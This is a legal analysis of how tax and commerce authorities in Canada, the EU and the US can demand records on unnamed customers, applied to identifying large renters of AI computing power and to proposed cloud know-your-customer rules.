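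## Hydro-Québec, Shopify and a Latvian website: tax demands in Canada and the European Union

Canada's tax agency can also demand the records of unnamed customers, but it doesn't have to show a judge any reason to suspect them. Under section 231.2 of the Government of Canada's *Income Tax Act* (1985), the Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) can order anyone to hand over information for any purpose related to enforcing the Act. If the information concerns people whom the CRA can't name, it must first apply to the Federal Court. A judge may approve the demand, with conditions if necessary, if sworn evidence establishes two things:

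1. The person or group is "ascertainable".
2. The CRA is making the demand to check whether the people in the group have complied with the Act.

Canadian law once also included versions of the other two tests for a John Doe summons, which require that there be a reasonable basis for suspecting the group and that the information not be readily available elsewhere.

### How Canada dropped the suspicion requirement

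In the late 1970s, Canada's tax authorities wanted to check whether people who traded commodity futures were reporting their income correctly. They asked a broker, James Richardson & Sons, for its clients' monthly statements. The firm sent statements that identified clients only by account number, and the authorities then demanded a list of the clients with their addresses.

In 1984 the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for the broker. It held that the authorities could demand records about someone's taxes only as part of a "genuine and serious inquiry" into specific people, and they had admitted that they weren't investigating any of the firm's clients. If the government wanted information about a whole class of traders, the Court said, it could issue a regulation that required regular returns about them. Under a standing reporting rule like this, the government doesn't have to make a separate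 demand each time.

Parliament instead created the procedure for unnamed people in 1986. According to the Federal Court's *Minister of National Revenue v. Hydro-Québec* (2018), a judge originally had to be satisfied that the two current conditions were met, that the group could reasonably be expected to have broken the tax law, and that the information wasn't more readily available elsewhere. These conditions were close to those the US Congress had set ten years before. Parliament repealed the last two in 1996 to make the CRA's task easier.

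The CRA wanted details of the properties sold by about 2,000 real estate agents in Montreal's southern suburbs. A judge approved the request, but a Federal Court judge reviewing it afterward canceled the approval because the agency had not shown that it was genuinely auditing each agent. In 2007 the Federal Court of Appeal reversed that decision. It held that Parliament had "permitted a type of fishing expedition" by repealing the two conditions, and that the CRA needed only a good-faith audit with some basis in fact.

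Canadians have two protections that Americans lack. In 1990 the Supreme Court of Canada held that a tax demand for documents is a seizure under the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, partly because it can reach private information held by third parties. In the United States, the third-party doctrine usually defeats a constitutional challenge to a demand for such information. The Canadian court still upheld the power to make such demands, because people can expect less privacy in a tax matter than in a criminal one.

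Since 2013, a second protection has let the company that holds the records take part before the judge decides. Coinbase and Kraken could argue their cases only after a judge had approved the summonses. But the Canadian procedure helps customers only if the company wants to object.

### Everyone who buys electricity at the business rate

In 2017 the Canada Revenue Agency applied for a list of the business customers who paid the general rate at Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public electric utility. The utility did not want to object. The request excluded households, government bodies and the largest industrial users, such as mines. The agency wanted each customer's name, phone number, billing address and contract dates, and the address of each place where they used electricity. It also asked whether the customer had received a late payment notice in the previous two years.

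None of this information showed what anyone earned. The CRA planned to match the list against its own files to find people who seemed to be running a business but had not filed all their returns. The agency would then pass the information to its other divisions for further checks.

Hydro-Québec told the court twice that it would comply. Justice Yvan Roy gave this no weight, because nobody represented the customers and he thought the court had to consider their interests. He told the CRA that he was reluctant to approve the demand, but he let it submit more evidence. The new evidence still did not show how many customers the demand covered. Hydro-Québec had 4.3 million customers, and CJAD 800's *Federal Court stops tax man's fishing expedition* put the number of business customers at more than 300,000.

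Roy refused to approve the demand. The CRA had argued that a group was ascertainable if somebody could identify it or mark its limits. Roy answered that this would make all the residents of Montreal an ascertainable group, so the condition would exclude nothing. He thought the trait defining the group had to be connected with tax. Real estate agents earn commissions and people who donate overvalued art claim deductions, so membership of either group is relevant to what a person owes, but paying the business rate for electricity is not.

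He also objected that the utility, not the CRA, decided who counted as a business customer. The CRA hadn't explained how the utility made that choice, and someone who worked from home might be on the list.

On the second condition, Roy held that contact details could not show whether anyone had obeyed the tax law. In his view, the CRA was looking for people to audit rather than auditing these customers. This is the least convincing part of his ruling, because the CRA, like the IRS in the Coinbase case, needed names before it could check for missing returns.

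Finally, Roy wrote that he would have refused even if the CRA had met both conditions. Under the Act, a judge "may" approve a demand, and an appeals court had held that the power would be unconstitutional without this discretion. Among his reasons for using it here, Roy wrote that nobody had told him even roughly how many people the demand covered. The CRA also wanted the data in electronic form so that it could compare whole databases, and it accepted no limit on how it would use the results.

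Months earlier, another judge of the same court had allowed a similar demand. The CRA wanted to identify businesses that had used PayPal over four years, as part of an effort against unreported commerce. According to Law Times' *Expectation of privacy with respect to business records was very low*, the judge was not troubled that the demand had no minimum transaction amount. Davies' *FC's Surprise Rejection of CRA Data Request* notes that the facts of the two cases look similar, although the PayPal demand included financial information. That difference supports Roy's distinction, since a business's total receipts are evidence of its income, unlike a late electricity bill.

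### The appeals court's looser test

The Federal Court of Appeal rejected Roy's test in 2020, in a case involving Roofmart, a building supplier. The CRA had asked Roofmart to identify contractors whose purchases reached $10,000 or $20,000 a year, depending on the period. Roofmart argued that the group was too generic, as Roy had said of the electricity customers. According to the Federal Court's *Minister of National Revenue v. Shopify Inc* (2025), the Court of Appeal held that a generic group can be ascertainable and that a minimum annual purchase is enough to define one.

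The appeals court also held that the size of the group and the availability of the information elsewhere are irrelevant. It said judges should not weigh the customers' privacy against the needs of tax enforcement, because Parliament has already done that.

The CRA had meanwhile applied again for information about Hydro-Québec's customers. In 2021 a judge acknowledged that the Roofmart decision would probably have changed the outcome, but dismissed the application because Roy had already decided the matter. The Federal Court of Appeal reversed this in 2023, holding that a refusal does not stop the CRA from asking again. But if the agency resubmits the same application without a satisfactory explanation or evidence, a judge may find that it is abusing its power.

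The CRA got its approval in June 2024. The Shopify judgment describes the approved group as a refined version of the one Roy rejected. But the appeals court had said the second application covered "virtually same clientele" and the same information, so it is unclear how much the CRA narrowed its demand. Hydro-Québec left it to the court to decide whether the group was ascertainable.

A group defined by buying computing power closely resembles Hydro-Québec's customers. All sorts of businesses buy both electricity and computing power, and buying a lot of either is not a sign of wrongdoing. On Roy's reasoning, a tax agency could not demand the names of a cloud company's largest customers, because renting chips has no particular connection to income tax. His objection would be much weaker if the agency were enforcing a law that applied to people because of how much computing power they used.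 The US export rule of November 2026 comes close to this, since its license requirement depends on an amount of computing power.

After the Roofmart decision, defining a group of customers by a minimum number of chips rented would probably make the group ascertainable in Canada. Providers could apply this threshold more easily than Hydro-Québec's business category, because they count the chips they rent out. The second condition would then be the main obstacle, because a government that wanted the list to find out who might be training powerful AI models would not be checking compliance with the Income Tax Act.

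### Shopify's merchants

The CRA lost a much larger case in 2025 because of how it had written its demand. Shopify, a Canadian company, sells software for running online stores. In 2023 the CRA applied for six years of records on Canadian merchants who used the software. It requested 21 items, including names, birth dates, Social Insurance Numbers, bank accounts, internet addresses, identity checks, and the number and total value of each year's transactions. Hundreds of thousands of accounts had been linked to a Canadian address during those years.

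Justice Régimbald, who decided the case, first considered what "ascertainable" means. Tax judges had interpreted the word in another part of the Act, which deals with pay for holding an office. They had held that the exact pay could be unknown at the start, as long as there was some formula for working it out. Régimbald applied the same idea to people. He thought the French version of the section, which uses *identifiable*, was consistent with this reading.

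Régimbald concluded that a group is ascertainable if its members' identities "can be readily made exact or determined with sufficient precision". The CRA does not need to know who the members are, and the group can be very large, but the company must be able to tell from the definition who belongs to it. He asked whether Shopify could apply the definition to its own records, whereas Roy had asked whether the defining trait was connected with tax.

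He held that Shopify could identify its "merchants". Judges had approved demands that used the same word for two payment companies in 2023. The CRA's draft went wrong in two other places:

1. It asked for the names of everyone "associated with" a merchant's account. That could include employees, contractors and former owners, who were not merchants.
2. It covered merchants who gave a Canadian address when they registered, but the CRA's sworn statement described merchants with a Canadian address associated with their account. A merchant who moved to Canada after registering would be in the second group and not the first.

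These drafting errors mattered because Shopify could have been held in contempt of court for supplying too little information, and risked breaking its contracts with its customers if it supplied too much. Régimbald thought the confusion about whom the CRA was targeting also made it unclear whether the demand was meant to check the targets' compliance.

The CRA might have caught both problems by discussing the draft with Shopify. The law does not require it to consult a company beforehand, but Régimbald pointed out that several successful demands had followed such discussions. Shopify also argued that it would need almost a decade to comply. Régimbald concluded that, even apart from the drafting, the evidence did not favor approval, though he thought judges had very little room to consider privacy.

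A demand to a compute provider could easily have the same defect. "Customers that rented more than 750 chips" could mean the account holder, the company that pays the bill or a reseller's clients. One company might also divide its rentals among several accounts. The government would have to decide which customers it meant and check that the provider could find them.

Régimbald refused a related demand for a different reason. Australia's tax office believed that some Canadian merchants on Shopify had sold enough to Australians to owe Australian sales tax, and the CRA asked for their records on its behalf. According to *CRA Information Requests* (Kreklewetz, 2026), the court found that group ascertainable but held that the CRA can make a demand about unnamed people only to check compliance with Canadian tax law. A treaty between the two countries let the CRA collect information for Australia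 only on people it could name.

The CRA appealed both rulings. It worried that the records would disappear because, it said, Shopify deletes information from inactive accounts after two years. Justice Nathalie Goyette ordered the company to keep the data, Deschamps (2026) reported in *Federal appeal court orders Shopify to retain data related to CRA case*. The order also put the appeal on a faster schedule, according to Carolino (2026) in *Federal Court of Appeal agrees to preserve data*. The appeals were still pending in April 2026, and the court had apparently not ruled on them by early December.

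Deletion is a problem for any class demand that a company fights for years. An order to preserve the records is a good solution, since the government doesn't see the data unless it wins.

### Records on foreign servers

In the Federal Court of Appeal's *eBay Canada Ltd. v. M.N.R.* (2008), the CRA wanted to identify Canadian "PowerSellers", members of an eBay program for people who sold more than a certain amount, and to learn their gross sales for 2004 and 2005. The program had about 10,000 members. eBay's Canadian companies did not own the records, which were on servers in the United States. They argued that the CRA should have used a separate section of the Act on information held abroad.

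Justice Evans rejected this because employees in Toronto and Vancouver could view the records on their screens. In a paragraph that the Ontario Bar Association reproduces, he wrote that the information was "as easily accessible as documents in their filing cabinets". The court therefore treated the information as located in Canada.

A cloud company with a Canadian office probably could not avoid a demand just by storing its billing records outside Canada. But the reasoning depends on which records the office's staff can open, so it would not clearly cover customers in other countries if the staff could open only Canadian accounts.

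### The Latvian car website

European Union law treats these demands mainly as a question of data protection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers the use of personal data by both companies and public authorities. In *‘SS’ SIA v Valsts ieņēmumu dienests* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, explained how the GDPR applies to class demands.

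The company SS ran a Latvian website where people advertised used cars. Barbey (2022) explains in *L’application du RGPD aux autorités fiscales* that sellers had to give details such as their name and phone number, the car's make, model and chassis number, and the price. Latvia's tax authority had direct access to this information until SS cut it off.

On August 28, 2018, the authority asked SS to restore its access to the chassis numbers. It also asked for information on every passenger car advertised from July 14 to August 31, and gave the company until September 3 to answer, according to Horten's *EU judgment tax authorities must comply with GDPR in connection with controls*. The period ended three days after the request, so it covered advertisements not yet posted. SS refused, and a Latvian court asked the Court of Justice how the GDPR applied.

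The Court ruled in February 2022 that a tax authority must follow the GDPR when it collects personal data from a company. The authority cannot exempt itself from the regulation's basic principles, which only legislation can limit, under conditions that the GDPR sets. A country that wants its tax authority to make such demands therefore needs suitable laws, which is Schroder's main point in *The GDPR does not prevent effective administration but requires appropriate legal bases*.

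Three of the basic principles matter most for a class demand:

1. Purpose limitation. The authority must collect the data for a specific, stated purpose. A general wish to have the data available for later is not enough.
2. Data minimization. The data must be limited to what the authority needs for that purpose. This applies both to the number of people covered and to the details taken about each of them.
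3. Accountability. The authority must be able to demonstrate that it has followed the other principles, so it can't simply leave the company to prove that the demand is excessive.

The Court did not forbid demands that cover everyone who places a certain kind of advertisement. Wahl (2022), in *CJEU Rules on Scope of GDPR for Tax Authority Requests*, summarizes its two conditions. The data must be necessary for the specific purposes for which the authority collects them, and the period they cover must be no longer than strictly necessary. The Court left the Latvian court to apply these conditions, as is usual when a national court asks for an interpretation.

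The authority has to justify its need for the data, but neither condition requires it to suspect the advertisers. This is the main difference from the American rule, under which a demand for every car seller's name would fail unless the IRS had some reason to think the group was underreporting. The GDPR also does not require a judge to approve the demand in advance, although a country's own law may.

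In practice, the necessity test could protect many of the same people as a suspicion requirement. Suppose a tax authority wants to find people who trade in cars without declaring the income. It probably doesn't need the name of someone who sold the family car once, so it could ask only for sellers who had posted five or more cars in a year. Unless the authority could show why this narrower request would fail, a demand for all sellers would be hard to defend. But if the narrower request would miss too many dealers, for instance because they advertised under several names, the authority might be able to justify demanding the full list without any evidence against most of the people on it.

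Judge Spero's necessity test in the Kraken case was similar, but he applied it to a group that the IRS had already shown some reason to suspect.

A European company also has more reason to examine a demand before complying than an American company shielded by a court order. According to Eubelius' *Information requested by the tax authorities* (2022), the Latvian case means a company risks breaking the GDPR itself if it gives personal data to a tax authority without further investigation. Hydro-Québec's willingness to comply would have been riskier in the EU.

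This protection would be fairly narrow for a list of the largest renters of AI chips, because the GDPR protects people, not companies. Most customers at the top of the list would be companies, and their names and total chip-hours would generally not be personal data. The necessity test would still apply to individuals who rented chips in their own names, to employees listed as contacts on company accounts, and to identity documents collected from a company's directors or owners.

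## US Commerce Department subpoenas and surveys that can reach sellers of computing power

A tax agency can ask about rented chips only where they affect someone's taxes, but the US Commerce Department has a more direct interest because its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls on AI chips. BIS also surveys American companies under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct industry to meet national defense needs. Companies must answer these surveys even if nobody suspects them or their customers of anything, and BIS can ask who those customers are.

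### What section 705 covers

Section 705 of the Act, codified as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president obtain information from "any person" by "regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The president can also demand reports, order a company to keep particular records, inspect its books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The information only has to be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforcing or administering the Act. An executive order has delegated this power to the Commerce Department.

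In 2003 Congress added that the power includes collecting information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. The Act defines national defense to include military programs, energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure. In October 2026 the Trump administration announced $42 million under the Act for a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). Grabow complained in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that presidents of both parties had subsidized favored industries under an "ever-expanding definition" of national defense. If the Act's definition covers a gas pipeline, it almost certainly covers a study of AI computing power.

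The Act allows the use of section 705 only after a "competent authority" has defined the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and only if no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data available on the subject.

The second condition resembles the rule that the IRS can't use a John Doe summons for information it can readily get elsewhere. But a judge decides whether the IRS has met that rule, while BIS makes the decision itself. BIS also reads the condition narrowly. In the 2015 notice that published its survey rules, BIS said it may ask for information another agency holds if that agency's data aren't available to BIS. So if the IRS already had a cloud company's customer list but tax secrecy stopped it from sharing it, BIS could still ask the company for a copy.

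Section 705 has no equivalent of the reasonable-basis requirement that the IRS must meet. If a company refuses to obey a subpoena, the government can ask a federal court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. The judge would probably apply the loose test from *Oklahoma Press* and *Morton Salt*. Willful failure to comply is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large cloud company, but its executives have reason to worry about prison.

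### A survey that asks for customers

BIS mostly uses section 705 to survey whole industries. It chooses companies likely to have relevant information, and a remote connection to the industry is enough. In the 2015 notice, the bureau gave the example of a raw material supplier several transactions away from the finished product. A company that rents out AI chips would be a much more obvious choice for a study of AI computing.

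The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it may ask about research, finances, sources of supply and customers, among other things. Its general guidance includes a small example of a class demand. If BIS asks a company for "a listing of your customers that order widget A", the company should list only those customers and not everyone it sells to. If widget A were an H100 chip rented by the hour, that list would be very close to the one a government might want from a compute provider.

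Under the rules, a company that BIS asks for specific information has not complied if it replies only with totals, so a provider couldn't simply report that 40 customers had each rented more than 750 chips. A confidentiality agreement with a customer does not excuse a company from answering. BIS can extend the deadline, but generally by no more than two weeks at a time, and the original deadline still applies while the company waits for a decision. Coinbase, by comparison, spent a year resisting and negotiating before it had to produce anything.

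BIS can excuse some companies, including those with no physical presence in the United States, those less than a year old, and those for which answering would take an undue amount of time. The first two exemptions could matter for computing power. The export rule of November 2026 is mainly about data centers abroad, and some of their operators may have no American office. A new cloud company could also rent out thousands of chips in its first year. BIS doesn't have to grant these exemptions, though it would have trouble enforcing a survey against an operator with no presence in the country.

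The White House budget office reviews each survey before BIS sends it out, to check that it collects only what the study needs. This review guards against badly designed surveys, but both offices work for the president. A judge sees the demand only if a company refuses to answer.

### The conflict with the Stored Communications Act

A compute provider would have a better reason than most companies to refuse a BIS survey, because the Stored Communications Act generally bars it from voluntarily giving customer records to the government. Section 705 authorizes subpoenas, and a subpoena would be enough to get customers' names, but a survey letter is not a subpoena. BIS's rule overrides private confidentiality agreements, but as a regulation it can't override the Stored Communications Act.

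The government could argue that Congress made the survey binding on cloud companies too when it allowed the president to get information by "regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". This argument is fairly weak, because the Stored Communications Act is the more specific law on these records and Congress passed it 36 years later. BIS could avoid the dispute by issuing a subpoena for the names.

BIS probably could not use a subpoena to get each customer's chip-hours or monthly bills, which a study of computing power might need. It could instead ask each provider for its total chip-hours, broken down by industry or country, because these totals reveal nothing about any one customer. It could then subpoena the names of customers above a threshold.

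### Who sees the answers

BIS must keep every survey answer confidential unless the head of the bureau, an under secretary of commerce, decides that doing so would harm the national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule risks the same fine and prison term as a company that refuses to answer.

Section 705 protects a customer well against a leak to competitors, but much less clearly against BIS itself. It restricts publication and disclosure of the information, not how the bureau uses it, and BIS also runs the export controls. If a provider's answers showed that a company in Singapore was renting thousands of chips for an undisclosed client, the export officials would want to know, and the rule does not obviously bar BIS from telling them. The provider could argue that the survey's stated purpose was a pretext if it could show that BIS had designed the survey to find export violations,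 but it would have to prove this in court.

The text also leaves some doubt about whether officials may share answers with other agencies. From 1953 to 1992 the section had a paragraph on information collected by the Office of Price Stabilization, which administered price controls during the Korean War. The paragraph barred officials from disclosing that information "either to the public or to another Federal agency", apart from Congress and the Justice Department. A customer could cite this as evidence that Congress considered sharing information with another agency a form of disclosure. The government could reply that Congress mentioned other agencies only in that paragraph, and later deleted it. The tax code, by contrast, has detailed rules on whether the IRS may share information with other agencies.

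A bill in Congress would raise the maximum fines to $100,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). It would also bar the president from using information collected under section 705 to obtain sensitive personal information, meaning details whose exposure could cause a person substantial harm or embarrassment. The restriction would help individuals who rented chips far more than companies that did.

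### An Act that keeps almost expiring

On December 5, 2026, the Defense Production Act was still in force but due to expire six days later. Congress has always given most of the Act an end date and has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950, though it let the Act lapse in October and November 2025. The annual defense law of December 2025 moved the deadline from January 30 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap funding law then moved it to December 11, according to its text in the Congressional Record. President Trump signed that law on September 2, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*.

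The House voted in July to extend the Defense Production Act through 2031 as part of this year's defense bill, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. The Senate had not brought its own version of the bill to the floor by late October, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). Another short extension looks more likely. Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26* reported that Representative Joe Courtney predicted in early December that Congress would extend the stopgap law into March 2027. A new stopgap would extend the Act only if it also renewed it.

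Section 705 might remain in force for a while if the Act lapsed. It gives the president its powers "while this chapter is in effect and for a period of two years thereafter", but a note in the U.S. Code refers readers to the Act's general expiry date for when the section ends. The government could argue that the two-year clause would have no effect if the section expired with the Act. A company could answer that an expired Act leaves little to administer except old contracts and old cases, so the clause can't support a new industry survey. The company's argument seems stronger against a new class demand. A lapse wouldn't help a company that had already ignored a survey, because the next section of the Act lets the government sue or prosecute for earlier violations.

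### Reports on AI models in 2024

The government has used section 705 to monitor AI. In 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models", or intended to. These are, roughly, powerful general-purpose AI models that could threaten national security if misused. The companies had to report:

1. how they were training the models and protecting the training from interference;
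2. who owned and held the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and how they were protecting them;
3. how the models did in red-team tests, in which people try to get a model to behave dangerously.

The order didn't name the section it relied on, but *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that it relied mainly on section 705. The department announced on social media that it had begun requiring reports by January 29, 2024. It had not published a rule when the Institute wrote, so outsiders could not see exactly what it was asking for.

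Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobbying groups questioned whether this was legal. One objection was that the Act is about production, not restriction, and another was that AI was not a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI found both objections legally doubtful. The first seems weak because a duty to report doesn't restrict anything. As for the second, section 705 doesn't mention an emergency.

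The Institute took two other points more seriously. BIS's earlier surveys had each described an industry at a single point in time, but the order required reports "on an ongoing basis". In 1992 President George H. W. Bush had also objected to using section 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data from American companies. Bush's remark isn't binding, and Congress partly answered it in 2003 by adding the sentence on industry studies, but the point about ongoing reports still stands.

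Nobody had sued over the order when the Institute wrote, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, so the legal question apparently never reached a court. The Institute thought it reasonably likely that the government would use the Act again to oversee AI. The second Trump administration has since used the Act for energy and minerals, mostly by paying companies to produce more.

Under this part of the order, each developer reported on its own models, so the government could not use these reports to find a developer that built a powerful model without disclosing it. Companies that rent out chips might notice such a developer, which is the main reason to ask them who their largest customers are.

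### Export controls on chips and on services

BIS's Export Administration Regulations require a license to export certain goods, software and data. Since October 2022 they have restricted the sale of advanced chips to China. In 2024 the Institute treated cloud rental as a loophole in the controls that the department hoped to close by proposing to require cloud companies to verify their foreign customers.

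One part of the rules already covered services. American companies and individuals need a license before they "support" certain activities, such as designing missiles or biological weapons, helping the military intelligence services of certain countries, or making certain advanced chips in China. Support includes any contract or service that "you know may assist or benefit" the activity. Renting out computing power is a service, so an American provider that knew a customer was designing missiles on its machines would apparently need a license, wherever the machines were. But training a large AI model isn't on the list, and because the rule depends on what the provider knows, it gives providers little reason to look closely at their customers.

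BIS can also write to a single company to say that a particular transaction needs a license. The requirement takes effect at once, without a public rulemaking. On August 26, 2022, BIS sent Nvidia such a letter about sales of certain chips to China and Russia. The agency could presumably send one to a cloud company about a suspicious customer, but it would have to know the customer's name first, so these letters become useful after a class demand has produced a list of customers.

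The November 2026 rule gives BIS a much better reason to subpoena records of the large customers of a data center covered by the rule. Whether an exporter has obeyed the rule's limit on computing power for Chinese companies depends on who is renting and how much, so the subpoena would check compliance with a specific law. Under *Morton Salt*, an agency with authority to ask for records doesn't need evidence that anyone has disobeyed the law.

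BIS could reasonably ask about more customers than those that admit to being Chinese, because a Chinese company could evade the limit by renting through a subsidiary or reseller registered elsewhere. BIS could argue that it needs the name and ultimate owner of every customer above the threshold, though most of those customers would be innocent. The IRS made the same argument about Coinbase's customers, with better evidence that many of them were breaking the law.

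This reasoning supports demands about foreign data centers that use American chips. It is a much weaker basis for demanding a list of the largest renters of computing power in Texas or Virginia, because the rule's license requirement doesn't depend on how much an American company rents in the United States.

Another law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, lets a president who has declared an emergency that comes at least partly from abroad "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" transactions that involve a foreign country or national. The law applies when a foreign company rents chips in Virginia, but not when an American company does.

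### Surveys and general monitoring

Section 705 therefore looks like the department's best existing power for a demand that includes American customers. Its text strongly supports such a demand, because the section applies to any person, requires no suspicion, and covers information that is merely "appropriate" to administering the Act. BIS has long read it to allow questions about customers. The bureau studied the American AI industry in 1994 and information technology supply chains in 2022, so a study of who uses the country's AI chips would not differ much from its past work.

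Such a study could have a genuine defense purpose. In a crisis the military might need computing power quickly, and officials would want to know how much a few large customers were using or had reserved and how many of those customers were foreign. A provider could object that BIS needs only totals, but section 705 doesn't limit the bureau to the least intrusive question. If BIS asked once, explained the study and kept the answers confidential, a court would probably enforce a subpoena for the names.

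A standing order to report every large customer each month would be harder to defend. In the government's favor, the president may act by regulation and may require both reports and record-keeping, and the 2003 sentence says the power "includes" industry studies without limiting it to them. But the reports must serve the administration of the Act. In the 2015 notice, BIS said its studies were meant to improve the competitiveness of industries that matter to national defense. Watching for companies that might be training a dangerous model is a different purpose, and nothing in the Act requires those companies to get permission or meet a safety standard.

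Judge Lynch rejected the NSA's phone-records program partly because the government had not tied the records to a particular inquiry. Section 705 has different wording and gives the president more discretion, so Lynch's reasoning would not settle a challenge to a Section 705 demand. But the government must define an inquiry's scope and purpose in advance, so a provider could make much the same objection to a demand with no end date.

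The government would have a stronger case for demanding customer records if it were using the Act's other powers over computing. Title I lets the president make companies fulfill defense contracts before other orders, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities". The Institute noted suggestions that officials could use the priority power to put the government ahead of other cloud customers in a crisis. That would be hard to do without knowing who was using the chips, so a regular list of large customers would help to administer the Act. The allocation power would come even closer to controlling who can train large models, but no president has used it since the Cold War. The bill in Congress would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies.

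## Rules that would make cloud providers identify and report their customers

A government that wants to know every month who rents the most chips can write a standing reporting rule instead of stretching a subpoena power. Such a rule requires every company of a certain kind to submit certain information without waiting for a demand. American banks, for example, must report a customer's cash transactions when they exceed $10,000 in a day, even if nobody suspects the customer of anything.

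Such a rule differs from a class demand in several ways:

| | Class demand | Standing reporting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who must answer | One company, or a few | Every company of the kind described |
| Suspicion | Some for a John Doe summons, none for many subpoenas | None |
| Who draws the line | An agency, for one inquiry | A legislature or agency, in advance and in public |
| Period | Usually the past, with a fixed end | The future, often with no end |
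| Main chance to object | The company refuses, and the agency goes to court | Companies and the public comment on the rule, or sue to block it |

Customers can read a standing rule before deciding whether to do business, and people who want to evade it can plan around it. Once banks had to report large cash transactions, people began splitting them across days and accounts, as Egan and Heim (2023) describe in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Coinbase's customers could do neither, because the IRS chose its threshold years after they had made their trades.

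Regular reporting can also make it unnecessary to demand records on a whole class of customers. For this reason, the IRS dropped from its demand the Coinbase customers whose payments the company had already reported on a tax form.

A know-your-customer rule requires a company to verify its customers' identities and keep the proof, but to give the government this information only on request. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule for cloud providers that combined this requirement with a reporting duty.

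### Checking foreign customers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), grew out of the difficulty of tracing foreign hackers. A foreign hacker can rent a server from an American cloud company, use it in an attack and move to another server before investigators catch up. If the hacker rented through a foreign reseller that doesn't record its customers' identities, a subpoena may produce no name. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI added reports on foreign companies that train powerful models.

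The rule would have applied to any American company that rents out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software, even as a free trial. It included American resellers but not the foreign subsidiaries of American providers. Each provider would have had to write and follow a program with roughly these steps:

1. Collect the customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email address, phone number and the internet addresses it connects from. If the customer is a company, also identify its beneficial owners, meaning the individuals who substantially control it or hold at least 25 percent of it.
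2. Work out whether the customer and all of its owners are American. If they are, the remaining steps don't apply.
3. Check the identity of the foreign ones, through documents or some other method, until the provider reasonably believes it knows who they are.
4. Decide when to refuse, restrict, monitor or close an account that it can't verify.
5. Keep the records for at least two years after the account closes or the customer last uses it.

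Providers would therefore have had to question everyone in order to find the foreigners, although they had to verify only the foreigners.

Most of this information would have stayed with the provider. Each year the provider would have certified to the department that its program met the standards and described its methods. It would also have listed its foreign resellers and reported how many customers it had and how many foreign accounts it had failed to verify. The certification didn't require a list of customers. But the bureau said one purpose of the checks was to help "facilitate law enforcement requests for such records", so it expected investigators to request the names later.

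The bureau decided not to require national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be too burdensome and providers could identify people without them. The IRS's trouble identifying Coinbase customers who had no taxpayer number on file suggests that this decision would have made some cloud customers harder to identify.

### Reporting foreign training runs

The part on AI was a true standing reporting rule. A provider would have had to report within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer's deal "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would have named the customer and its ultimate owner and given their addresses, payment details and internet addresses. It would also have given the estimated number of calculations used in training, the start and end dates, the model of chip, and how the developer protected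 the finished model from theft. Foreign resellers would have had to send the same report to the American provider, which would have passed it on.

The duty depended on what the provider knew. The bureau defined knowledge to include awareness that something was highly probable, and it would infer that awareness if a company willfully avoided the facts. In one of its examples, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in cloud credits. If the investor has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train such a model, it has to report the deal.

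The rule didn't specify the technical conditions, however. The department planned to publish them later and update them as the technology changed, and it mentioned the amount of computing power as one possible condition. This would have let the department keep up with the field, but nobody commenting on the proposal could tell how many customers it would expose.

### Exemptions and penalties

A provider that ran its own program to detect and stop abuse of its services could apply for an exemption from the identity checks. The Commerce Secretary would consult the defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs before granting one. The Secretary would also consider whether the provider voluntarily gave law enforcement forensic information, as far as other laws allowed. This factor is awkward for a cloud company because the Stored Communications Act bars it from volunteering most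 customer records. No exemption covered the reports on AI training.

The penalties came from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the emergency law on foreign transactions that both presidents had used. A civil penalty could reach the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. A willful violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The Defense Production Act's penalties for ignoring a survey are much lighter.

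The Secretary could also have barred or restricted cloud accounts for a particular foreign customer, or for customers in a whole country, after finding reasonable grounds to think they were using American cloud services for cyberattacks.

### Cost, evasion and customers who might leave

The department had asked for comments in 2021, before it drafted the rule, and received 21. Many of the people and companies who wrote in supported identity checks, but they raised several objections:

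- Skilled hackers would get around the checks.
- Compliance would cost providers a lot. Providers had no common practice at the time, though most asked for an email address and a payment method.
- Collecting the data might conflict with the GDPR or with California's privacy law.
- Foreign customers might move to foreign providers. Commenters made this point about the power to restrict accounts, but it applies to identity checks too.

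The bureau answered the second objection best. It let each provider design checks to suit its size and risks, and it let resellers adopt their supplier's program. It estimated that checking and recording one customer's identity would take 20 minutes on average. Its estimate of the total annualized cost was much less useful, ranging from $270,672 to $171.7 million. The range was wide mostly because the bureau didn't know how many companies resell cloud services. The low estimate counted 25 providers, and the high estimate added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the country, most of which probably don't sell cloud services.

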